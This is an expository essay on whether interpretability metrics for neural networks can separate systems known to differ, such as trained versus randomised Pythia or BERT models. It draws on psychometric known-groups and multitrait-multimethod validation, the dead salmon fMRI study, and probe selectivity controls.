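# Testing whether interpretability metrics can tell apart systems known to differ

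## What interpretability metrics score, and how a bad one goes unnoticed

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. The intermediate results for a particular input are called activations. Anyone with access to the network can read every weight and activation, but working out what they mean is much harder. Researchers have devised many procedures for producing explanations, as well as interpretability metrics, which are numbers meant to show how good an explanation is.

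Researchers use these metrics mostly to argue that one procedure beats another, but the metrics may come to matter more. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that interpretability could itself become a way of evaluating AI models, richer than benchmark accuracy, if people could trust it. That trust would depend a good deal on the metrics.

The experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) involves a system, a method, an explanation and a metric, which are easy to confuse. The *system* was a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, from the Pythia family. The *method* had two steps. First the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, which broke the model's activations down into thousands of simpler patterns called latents.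 Then a second language model read passages on which a given latent was active and wrote a short description of what the passages had in common. That description was the *explanation*. Finally, the researchers gave the second model the description and further examples, and had it pick out where the latent was active. Its success rate, the auto-interpretability score, was the *metric*.

A high score here is evidence that a description fits a latent. It is also evidence about Pythia only if the latent reflects something about Pythia, which the metric doesn't test. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) write the score as a function of the network, a set of test inputs and the text of the description. The method that produced the description is not an input, so a metric of this kind will score a description from any source, including one that a researcher wrote by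 hand and knows to be wrong.

### Five methods and their usual scores

A **saliency map** marks the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier's decision. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed one from the gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class changes when a single pixel changes slightly. The faster the change in either direction, the brighter the pixel on the map. The usual metrics for these maps are deletion and insertion, proposed in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the pixels the map ranks highest, and records the network's probability for the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is a better score. Insertion restores pixels to a blurred image in the same order, and a larger area is better.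 Both metrics are still used, for instance in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the simplest kind, which can only draw straight boundaries between classes. The usual metric is accuracy on examples held back from training. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in some recoverable form, but not that the network uses it.

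**Sparse autoencoders.** Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is itself a small network. It rewrites each vector of activations $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j ,$$

where the $d_j$ are the dictionary's directions and nearly all of the coefficients $z_j$ are zero. A latent is one entry of the dictionary together with its pattern of coefficients. The dictionaries are big: Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 entries for a single layer of a fairly small language model. One common metric is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ recovers. It runs from 0, no better than always guessing the average, to 1.

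The other common metric is the auto-interpretability score, which comes in several versions. In *simulation*, a language model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on each word, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In *detection*, the model only has to identify which passages activate the latent. In *fuzzing*, some words in each passage are marked, and the model has to identify the passages where the marks fall on the words that activate the latent. *Circuit Insights* (2025) lists another group of scores, which test a description against how the network's output changes when a researcher intervenes on the latent.

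**Circuits.** A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. Researchers usually score a circuit on faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, meaning that those activations are replaced with zeros, averages or values from another input. Many also remove the circuit and check that the behaviour degrades. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour, so even accepted circuits are partial explanations.

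**Alignment with an algorithm.** In the most ambitious explanations, a network carries out a particular algorithm step by step. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher hypothesizes that it adds the first two, stores their sum, and then adds the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then replaces the activations thought to hold the stored sum in the first run with those from the second. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

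### Why a bad metric goes unnoticed

Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph of several sheep in which a well-known image classifier also detects a cow. Anyone can see the mistake by looking at the photograph, but an explanation of *why* the classifier detected a cow cannot be checked this way, because nobody knows the correct explanation for a real network. If somebody did, there would be little need for an explanation method. Korznikov and colleagues note that, for SAEs, it is hard to determine whether a dictionary has recovered a network's true features without knowing what those features are.

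Human judgement is the obvious substitute, and it was once the standard one for saliency maps. Researchers compared each map with a box that people had drawn around the object. The objection in *RISE* seems decisive to me if the aim is to learn what the network used. A network may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, or cars by the road. In the second case, a map that correctly highlights the road scores lower than one that wrongly highlights the car. Barez and colleagues see a similar problem across the field, where researchers pay less attention to whether an explanation is faithful than to how informative it looks, which favours persuasive explanations.

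Deletion and insertion don't rely on human judgment, but they make their own assumptions. A half-erased image is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the network may be responding to the erasing itself. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the pixels restored to a blank canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may label it a balloon. They chose a blurred canvas for insertion partly for this reason. That was sensible, but the score now depends on the choice of canvas, and we can't tell from the score by how much.

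Probes are the clearest example of a misleadingly high score. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary was randomly assigned one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels and kept it wherever it appeared. The random labels were unrelated to grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which label each word had.

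| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference ("selectivity") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the two probes are equally good evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The control shows that the more flexible probe would have done nearly as well even if there were no grammar to find. Researchers still use such controls. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports each probe's margin over control probes.

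An incomplete explanation can also get a perfect score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example in which a network receives a single bit, two internal nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If B is ablated by setting it to 0, A alone still gives the right output for every input, and B does the same if A is ablated. So the circuit containing only A, the circuit containing only B and the circuit containing both all get perfect faithfulness scores. A researcher who had found only A could not tell from the score that B existed. The omission shows up only when a node's value is swapped for a different one. If A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. This gap is easy to spot in such a small network, but would not be in one with billions of weights.

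Common research practice does not make up for the lack of known correct answers to check metrics against. Oikarinen and colleagues put 19 existing methods for evaluating neuron descriptions into a common notation and found no agreement on which to use, and often no theoretical justification for the choice. *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026) reports that researchers rarely validate a metric outside the setting in which it was developed. It asks anyone who proposes a metric to write down how a method could score highly without improving the property of interest, which evaluation papers seldom do. A bad metric can go unnoticed because its scores still rise from one method to the next, which looks like progress.

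### The dead salmon

Neuroscience offers a way to test metrics without an answer key. For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then ran a standard analysis, which divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and tests each one for a change in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the test, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

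The cause was the number of tests. The researchers tested each voxel at a probability threshold of one in a thousand, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false alarms from noise alone. When they applied either of two standard corrections for multiple comparisons, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. The major software packages already included these corrections. Yet in the journal version, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of 260 relevant articles published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not corrected for multiple comparisons, and only 9 of 42 presentations at one conference poster session had done so.

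The study is a good example for interpretability research to follow because it showed that an analysis was faulty using only the knowledge that a dead fish does not recognise emotion. The researchers had no theory of how a living brain recognises it, and no correct brain map to compare with theirs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the idea to interpretability, using "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its example is BERT, a widely studied language model, with all its weights randomised. When the random network was given 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated with whether the review was favourable, by the usual uncorrected standard of significance. A probe trained on those activations also beat chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons removes the correlations,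 much as it did for the fish. It does not help in harder cases, where a result is well above chance but a randomised network produces one nearly as large. Interpretability can therefore use the same kind of test as the salmon study, but it will often need a different remedy.

### Three places where the fault may lie

The salmon result was easy to interpret because nobody disputed that the fish was dead. Comparisons between networks are rarely so clear. Suppose a researcher runs the same method on a trained Pythia model and a copy with random weights, and the explanations get the same auto-interpretability score for both models. Something has gone wrong, but there are three possible causes.

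The *metric* may be missing an important difference between the two sets of descriptions. Perhaps it gives a trivial description and a deep one the same score as long as each predicts when its latent is active.

The *method* may be at fault. The SAE may pick up patterns that both networks get from the text and miss whatever training added. In that case, the two sets of descriptions are equally accurate, and the metric correctly scores them alike.

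Alternatively, the *belief that the systems differ in the relevant respect* may be false. Heap and colleagues point out that a random network may preserve, or even amplify, structure already present in its input, in which case an SAE could be describing that simple computation faithfully. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the same thing with probes for parts of speech in BERT. Much of the part-of-speech information is already in the vectors that represent individual words before any further processing, and it survives a pass through random layers, so a probe that finds it there is correct. The trained and random networks differ in what they have learned, but much less in how readily parts of speech can be read from them, so a metric of readability should give them similar scores.

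A researcher can narrow down these possibilities by testing the metric separately, rather than by repeating the comparison. Because a metric can score explanations from any source, the researcher can give it a correct explanation and a spoiled one for the same system. If the two score the same, the metric is at fault, because the method played no part. If the correct one scores better and the two networks still tie, the fault is more likely in the method or in the belief that the networks differ. Deciding between those requires independent evidence about the networks, such as knowledge of how they were built.

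Psychologists have long tested questionnaires on groups already known to differ. Interpretability metrics could be held to the same standard and required to separate known cases before anyone trusts their scores on unknown ones. The main argument for this is that little more than plausibility supports the scores of a metric that has never been tested on a known case. One objection is that the known cases are mostly artificial. A metric might do well on a toy network with a planted circuit and badly on a commercial language model. It might also fail on networks with random weights, which don't need explaining, and still rank explanations of real networks correctly. Oikarinen and colleagues treat passing their own checks as necessary for a reliable metric but not sufficient. Even that is a strong requirement, because it assumes that the chosen systems differ in the respect the metric is supposed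 to measure. If they don't, the test will reject a sound metric.

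## How psychometrics tests an instrument on groups known to differ

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that builds tests and questionnaires and works out what their scores mean. Psychologists who measure anxiety have much the same problem as researchers who explain networks, because nobody can observe the correct value directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls an attribute like anxiety a construct, meaning that a theory postulates it and psychologists assume it shows up in test scores. A school that wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give both to the same pupils and compare the results. Anxiety has no such benchmark, so psychologists have to use indirect evidence to support an anxiety scale.

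Some of that evidence comes from comparing groups. If our understanding of a construct leads us to expect two groups to differ, Cronbach and Meehl wrote, the expectation "may be tested directly". Their example was a scale of attitudes towards the church, whose makers had shown that church members and people who did not go to church scored differently. If the two groups had scored alike, it would have been hard to believe that the scale measured attitudes to the church, even though some people attend out of habit rather than because they view the church favourably.

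Cronbach and Meehl also expected the groups' scores to overlap, so a bigger difference between groups is not always a better result. Some churchgoers are lukewarm and some non-churchgoers are devout, so a scale that separated the two groups perfectly would probably be measuring attendance. They were similarly suspicious of any intelligence-test question that correlated 0.95 with age among primary-school children.

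### The procedure, worked through for a depression questionnaire

The PHQ-9 is a questionnaire that patients fill in before seeing a doctor. It has nine questions, one for each symptom in the standard American criteria for depression. Patients score each symptom from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested it on groups of patients with different diagnoses.

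In a known-groups test, the researcher first states the construct, here the severity of a person's depression over the past two weeks, and uses it to predict which groups should differ and in which direction. People with major depression should score highest, people with a milder depressive disorder next, and people with neither lowest. The researcher should make this prediction before seeing any scores, because almost any difference can be explained afterwards. Including more groups makes the prediction less likely to come true by chance. An instrument unrelated to depression would put two groups in the right order half the time, but three groups only one time in six.

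Next, someone has to decide who belongs in which group without using the instrument. In this study, a psychologist or psychiatric social worker telephoned 580 of the patients within 48 hours after they filled in the questionnaire and diagnosed them without knowing their scores. The researchers could then compare the scores of the three groups.

| Interviewer's diagnosis | Patients | Mean score | Standard deviation | Scored 10 or more |
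|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 41 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 88% |
| Other depressive disorder | 65 | 10.4 | 5.4 | 52% |
| No depressive disorder | 474 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 7% |

The means fall in the predicted order, and the top and bottom groups differ by about 3.4 standard deviations, which is very large. Kroenke and colleagues also report an area under the curve of 0.95. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with major depression scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so a useless questionnaire would get 0.5.

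The groups were less independent of the questionnaire than the blind interviews suggest. The interviewers asked about the same nine symptoms, so if those symptoms are a poor account of depression, both the interview and the questionnaire will be wrong. How well the questionnaire appears to perform also depends on the type of interview used to decide who is depressed. *Performance evaluation of a novel screening tool for depressive episodes in COMISA* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of about 44,500 people in which a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more picked out 88 per cent of the people identified as depressed in semi-structured interviews, but only 67 to 75 per cent of those identified in fully structured interviews.

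Sometimes nobody can say for certain who belongs where. Jewsbury and Bowden (2014), in *A Description of Mixed Group Validation*, describe a statistical model for this situation. The researcher takes two groups that each contain some people with the condition and some without, and needs only an estimate of the proportions. If a share $b$ of a group has the condition, the share that tests positive should be

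$$p = b\,s + (1-b)\,f ,$$

where $s$ is the share of affected people who test positive and $f$ is the share of unaffected people who do. Two groups give two equations, which is enough to find $s$ and $f$. Suppose that 80 per cent of patients at one clinic and 20 per cent at another have a disorder, and that 70 and 30 per cent test positive. Then the test catches about 83 per cent of affected people and wrongly flags about 17 per cent of the rest. The calculation relies on $s$ and $f$ being the same at both clinics, which they often are not if one clinic sees sicker patients.

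### Telling groups apart and telling constructs apart

Two kinds of evidence have confusingly similar names. *Discriminative* evidence is a difference in scores between groups, such as the gap between 17.1 and 3.3 in the table above. *Discriminant* evidence is a low correlation between the instrument and measures of other constructs. For example, a depression scale should not also measure back pain.

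Kroenke and colleagues compared PHQ-9 scores with six scales from a general health survey. In absolute value, the correlation was strongest with mental health (0.73) and weakest with physical functioning (0.37) and bodily pain (0.33). This is roughly the pattern one would hope for from a depression questionnaire. Even the weakest correlation is well above zero, which is expected because depression and pain often occur together.

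An instrument can easily have the first kind of evidence without the second. The standard example is a test of social intelligence that American psychologists used in the 1930s. Its three subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of ordinary mental ability at 0.29 to 0.40, even when the paired subtests used different kinds of question. The test might well have separated good salespeople from bad ones, but these figures don't suggest that it measured anything besides general ability.

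Campbell and Fiske (1959) discuss that example in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, which gave psychologists a systematic way to look for such problems. They observe that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. For example, children who rate their classmates may give the popular ones high marks for everything. Ratings of courtesy and honesty will then correlate strongly, whether or not polite children are more honest than others. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher has to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and tabulate the correlations among all the scores.

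The table below is part of one that Campbell and Fiske assembled from a 1934 study in which schoolchildren judged one another and took a word-association test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent a measure's results are.

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Courtesy, classmates** | (0.82) | | | |
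| **Honesty, classmates** | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| **Courtesy, word test** | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| **Honesty, word test** | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for a table like this:

1. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree, which they call convergent validity. Here the correlations are 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty, which is hardly any agreement.
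2. Those correlations should be higher than the ones between scores that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske admit that this seems too obvious to need stating, but the children's data fail it. Classmates' ratings of honesty predict the courtesy score on the word test (0.14) slightly better than their ratings of courtesy do.
3. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured in the same way. The 0.74 between the two sets of classmates' ratings shows how badly this fails.
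4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method the researcher uses. It takes at least three traits to check this.

Most of the real tables Campbell and Fiske found did badly. In a study of military leadership, subordinates rated their officers, and the officers rated themselves. Of the 11 variables, one met the second requirement and none met the third. Comparing methods matters for interpretability because many metrics share a method. Two scores that depend on the same language model's reading of the same passages may agree because of that model, much as the children's ratings agreed because of popularity.

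### Why a pass is weak evidence

A known-groups test can't establish which difference between the groups an instrument responds to. In the study of 580 patients, a five-question scale of general mental health reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 for major depression, against 0.95 for the PHQ-9. A researcher with only the general scale could have reported an excellent known-groups result and concluded that the scale measured depression. It is also unclear whether patients with the same PHQ-9 total always have the same amount of one thing. *Assessing the Construct Validity of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 in Measuring Severity* (Agrawal, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2026) quotes a calculation that there are 101 ways for two patients to score 10 each without sharing a symptom.

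The problem is probably worse for networks. A trained network and a randomised copy differ in what they have learned, but they may also differ in the size of their activations, in how much those activations vary between inputs, and in many other ways. A metric that tracked any one of these differences could separate the two networks.

The test is even easier to pass when the groups are extreme. The PHQ-9 separates major depression from no depression well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95. But doctors also need to distinguish major depression from milder disorders, and the means of those two groups are only about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The published distribution of scores implies an area of about 0.77 for that comparison.

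In a classic 1978 paper, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test may appear far better than it is if the patients in a study cover too narrow a range of illness and health. They blamed this problem, along with a lack of independence between test and diagnosis, for the early enthusiasm and later disappointment over two medical tests. One measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors had hoped would reveal cancer.

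The reason is easiest to see when an illness is a matter of degree. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, simulated a test that measures an underlying quantity, such as blood sugar, with some error. A person counts as ill if the true value is above a threshold, so the test mostly misclassifies people near it. When a fifth of the population was ill and people's values formed a single hump, the test correctly identified 85 per cent of the ill and 95 per cent of the healthy. When the values formed two well-separated humps, with a fifth of people still ill, those figures rose to 98 and 99 per cent because fewer people were near the threshold.

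Studies of published evaluations have measured this inflation using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among the ill divided by the odds among the healthy. In a sample of 218 evaluations, those that compared ill patients with a separately recruited control group gave odds ratios about 3.0 times as high as those that tested an ordinary clinical population (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A threefold inflation would make a test that correctly classifies about 88 per cent of each group appear to classify about 93 per cent correctly. A later analysis of 487 studies estimated a factor of 4.9 for comparisons of severe cases with healthy people, but only five studies had that design and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37, so this estimate adds little to the first. The inflation also seems to vary a lot between tests. In the later analysis, it was severe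 for a test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol.

Inflation of this kind can change decisions. Usher-Smith and colleagues imagine a doctor considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds, about 10 per cent of whom have such an infection. The doctor first finds a study that compared infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with people attending an orthopaedic clinic. Its figures imply that a patient who tests positive has a 78 per cent chance of infection. A second study tested the general population, and its figures imply a 50 per cent chance. The doctor might reasonably prescribe antibiotics based on the first study but hesitate based on the second.

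Comparing a trained network with one that has entirely random weights is about as extreme a test as possible. A metric that can tell these two apart may still be unable to tell a good explanation of a trained network from a slightly worse one, which is what researchers usually want it to do.

### The objection that validity is about causes

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden objected to the whole approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations and group differences do not make a test valid. For example, shoe size would pass a known-groups test as a measure of reading ability because it separates ten-year-olds from six-year-olds, but differences in reading ability do not cause differences in shoe size.

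One reply is that this definition of validity doesn't explain how to find out whether a test is valid. A causal link between depression and a questionnaire score is no easier to observe than depression itself, so a psychologist who accepts the definition still has to argue from group differences, correlations and whatever experiments are possible. Cronbach and Meehl were already close to asking about causes when they asked which constructs "account for variance in test performance". They also expected researchers to rule out rival explanations, which a single group difference cannot do.

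Other psychologists want a broader definition of validity. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), included the social consequences of using a score. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that those in the debate have not all agreed on a definition. The causal definition suits interpretability metrics well, because researchers can change a network and check whether the score changes too.

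### What carries over to neural networks

Psychologists must compare existing groups because they cannot randomly assign people to have a condition such as depression. People with depression also differ from others in their medication, their sleep and often their income. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can copy a network exactly, change one thing in the copy and score both. The change might be planting a circuit or replacing some or all of the weights with random values. Any systematic difference in the scores must then come from the change or from any side effects it had.

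Other practical difficulties are smaller with networks than with people. The researcher usually knows for certain which network has the random weights, so there is no equivalent of a mistaken diagnosis. The researcher can run the same test on a network a thousand times without fatigue or memory of earlier answers affecting the results. If the groups might be too extreme, the researcher can build intermediate cases, for instance by randomising only part of a network.

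The harder problem is defining the construct. Psychiatrists argue about depression, but they have an agreed list of nine symptoms. Interpretability researchers have nothing comparable for "interpretable" or "faithful", and without a definition they can't derive which groups should differ. If a trained and a randomised network get the same auto-interpretability score, the result is harmless for a score only meant to measure how well descriptions fit latents, but it nearly refutes one meant to measure what the latents reveal about training. Researchers who don't say beforehand which construct they mean can choose the more favourable interpretation after seeing the result.

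Cronbach and Meehl did not think that a science needs a precise construct before it can start measuring. The concept of temperature began with the observation that some things feel hotter than others. People came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with that feeling, but it gave steadier results, and physics eventually explained why it worked. By then nobody would have rejected a thermometer because a room felt warmer than the reading. Crude contrasts between networks could likewise serve as a first check until better instruments replace them. For now, though, interpretability researchers still need to be able to reject a metric because it disagrees with such a contrast.

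### A psychometric study of concept metrics

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) applied several of these psychometric methods to interpretability metrics for two constructs, readability and faithfulness. A concept here is anything inside a network that can be more or less active, including a single neuron or an SAE latent. *Readability* is how easily people can understand a concept. *Faithfulness*, which here applies to single concepts instead of circuits, is how well a concept reflects the network's internal workings. They measured faithfulness by how much the network's output changes when they remove the concept or strengthen it slightly.

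They tested seven measures of each construct, mainly on the middle layer of a small Pythia model, using 100 randomly chosen neurons and 100 SAE latents. Most of the readability measures calculate the similarity in meaning among the words that activate a concept, or among the words the concept makes the network more likely to produce. The remaining one is the simulation version of the auto-interpretability score.

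The first check was reliability, meaning whether a measure gives consistent results. The researchers ran each measure twice and correlated the results. They also split the text into ten batches and calculated Cronbach's alpha,

$$\alpha = \frac{J}{J-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}{\sigma_{\text{all}}^2}\right),$$

where $J$ is the number of batches, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the concepts' scores on batch $j$, and $\sigma_{\text{all}}^2$ is the variance of their totals. If the batches rank the concepts alike, the totals vary much more than the separate batches do and alpha approaches 1. If the batches are unrelated, it is near 0. Li and colleagues required 0.9 on both tests, a conventional minimum in psychometrics.

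Four measures failed. Repeated runs of the auto-interpretability score did not agree well enough, which the researchers attributed to random sampling by the language model that produces it. Two readability measures based on how often words occur together, and one faithfulness measure, varied too much from batch to batch. The other ten passed, but they involve no randomness and return the same number every time, so they would pass the repeat test even if they did not measure what they were meant to.

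To check validity, Li and colleagues asked three people to rate the readability of each concept. The raters agreed fairly well, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.73 and 0.79. The best automatic measure of the activating words, which compares their meanings using a language model's numerical representations of them, had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the human ratings. The auto-interpretability score, despite its unreliability, had a rank correlation of 0.54 and a slightly higher Pearson correlation, 0.70 against 0.68. Li and colleagues recommend their measure as a cheap substitute for human ratings. Its low cost is a better reason to use it than the small difference in accuracy, since the auto-interpretability score cost them about a dollar per concept.

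They then made a multitrait-multimethod table of the reliable measures. Faithfulness measures correlated with one another at about 0.5 on average and with readability measures at only 0.0 to 0.3, which is some evidence that the two constructs are distinct. But faithfulness measures correlated more strongly with each other when they shared a way of changing the network or comparing its outputs. Campbell and Fiske warned about this influence of method, and it means that part of the 0.5 may have little to do with faithfulness.

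Whether a correlation in the table counts as a success also depends on how the constructs are defined. Readability judged from the words that activate a concept correlated at less than 0.15 with readability judged from the words the concept promotes. Li and colleagues count this as a success because they treat the two as different properties. Someone who treated readability as a single property would have to count it as a failure of convergent validity.

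The study came closest to a known-groups test when it compared sources of concepts. SAE latents scored higher than neurons on every measure, as the researchers expected, and a concept they trained on labelled examples of harmful questions scored higher still. But the expectation that latents would beat neurons is the kind of belief about interpretability methods that metrics are supposed to test, and the trained concept was a single case compared with averages of 100 cases. The researchers did not include a randomised network, so a measure could have passed all their checks and still given the same scores to Pythia and to an untrained copy.

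## Choosing systems that are known to differ

A researcher who copies a network for a known-groups test can change the copy in many ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several and recommends that researchers always report which they chose, because different changes test different claims. Several of these changes need no retraining, so limited compute is rarely an obstacle.

The table below compares a trained language model with the main alternatives. An embedding is the vector that represents a word or part of a word before the network processes it. A block is one of the repeated groups of layers that make up the model.

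| Contrast | What stays the same | What differs | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network at initialisation | Architecture, inputs | Everything learned, and the scale of the weights | The score depends on training |
| All weights redrawn with the trained mean and variance | Architecture, inputs, scale of each weight matrix | Everything learned apart from that scale | The score depends on how training arranged the weights |
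| The same, keeping the trained embeddings | Also what training stored in the embeddings | What the later layers learned | The score depends on learned processing after the embeddings |
| A fresh random embedding each time a word occurs | All the later weights | Any link between a word and its vector | The score falls to chance without usable input |
| One block re-initialised | Every other block | What that block learned | The score depends on that block |
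| Activations rotated at random | The layer's information and the network's output | What each single neuron responds to | The score depends on individual neurons |
| Partly trained checkpoints | Architecture, starting weights, training procedure | Amount of training | The score follows learning as it happens |
| Shuffled or random labels | The network and its activations | The link between activations and labels | A probe's score reflects the property, not the probe's own capacity |
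| Planted structure, present or absent | Ideally, everything else | The planted part | The score detects that particular structure |
| An oracle and a spoiled explanation | The network | Whether the explanation is correct | The metric ranks a correct explanation above a wrong one |

An oracle is the most direct check on a metric, but it requires knowing the correct explanation. In the two-node network from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the oracle is the circuit containing both nodes. Faithfulness gives it the same score as the one-node circuits, and adding a preference for smaller circuits ranks both of those incomplete circuits above the oracle.

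### Why one randomised network can't replace another

"Randomised network" can mean several things, and Heap and colleagues used three versions in their study of Pythia. One was the network saved before its first training step. For the other two, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random values from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, except that one version kept the trained embeddings.

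The network at initialisation is an imperfect comparison for the trained network because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement. A metric that separates the two may only be detecting larger activations. Redrawing the weights at random at the trained scale removes much of that difference. On some measures, the redrawn networks were closer to the trained network than the initial network was, and Heap and colleagues suspect that weight scale is the reason.

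Keeping the trained embeddings changes the test again, because embeddings can hold a lot of learned information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes linear probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia model's activations for their names. At the embeddings, the probes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in the coordinates. With every block after the embeddings randomised, they still explained about 38 per cent at the last layer. Somebody who didn't know that the embeddings were trained might conclude that a random network contains a map of the world, but any such map came from training. A comparison with a fully randomised network could lead to the opposite mistake, which is to credit the later layers with geographic information that was already in the embeddings.

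Random layers can also improve a probe's accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced all the weights of ELMo above the embeddings with random matrices. A probe for parts of speech reached 91.3 per cent accuracy on the embeddings alone, 95.7 per cent after the random layers and 97.8 per cent after the first trained layer. The random layers account for 4.4 of the 6.5 points gained over the embeddings because even they mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and context helps to identify a part of speech. For labelling types of phrase, the three figures were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4 per cent, so most of the gain came from training. A researcher who wants to know what the later layers learned should therefore compare them with random layers on the same embeddings, not just with the embeddings.

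In the contrast with fresh random embeddings, the later weights are all trained. Heap and colleagues drew a new noise vector every time a word occurred, so the network could not tell that two occurrences were the same word. This is a negative control, on which they expected auto-interpretability to perform at chance. A metric that gives this control a high score has a serious fault, but a low score shows only that the metric depends on some structure in the input.

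Some metrics are not meaningful for a randomised network. One common SAE score measures how much of a language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. A random network has almost no predictive ability to preserve, so Heap and colleagues regard the score as meaningful only for the trained network.

Re-initialising only part of a network allows a more specific claim, but makes a null result harder to interpret. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared saliency maps from before and after. Only one of three similarity measures detected the change. The paper attributes this to those weights having little effect on how its methods trace a decision back to the pixels. So if a map barely changes, it may not reflect what the network learned, or the randomised weights may have had little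 influence on it.

### Random labels and selectivity

Random labels leave the network alone and change what a probe has to learn. In the control task of Hewitt and Liang, each word type keeps one random label wherever it occurs, and the labels are as frequent as the real ones. Selectivity is the difference between the probe's two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the random labels}.$$

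The control must give each word type one fixed random label. If every occurrence had its own random label, there would be nothing to learn, and any probe would score at chance on new text. Selectivity would then be accuracy minus a constant. With fixed labels, the control measures how accurate a probe can be through memorisation alone. The survey by Barez and colleagues describes the control only as random labels assigned to inputs and doesn't mention that they are fixed for each word type.

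A probe can have high accuracy but very low selectivity, as the more flexible ELMo probe for parts of speech did. A more extreme case came from a task in which the probe had to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 per cent on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

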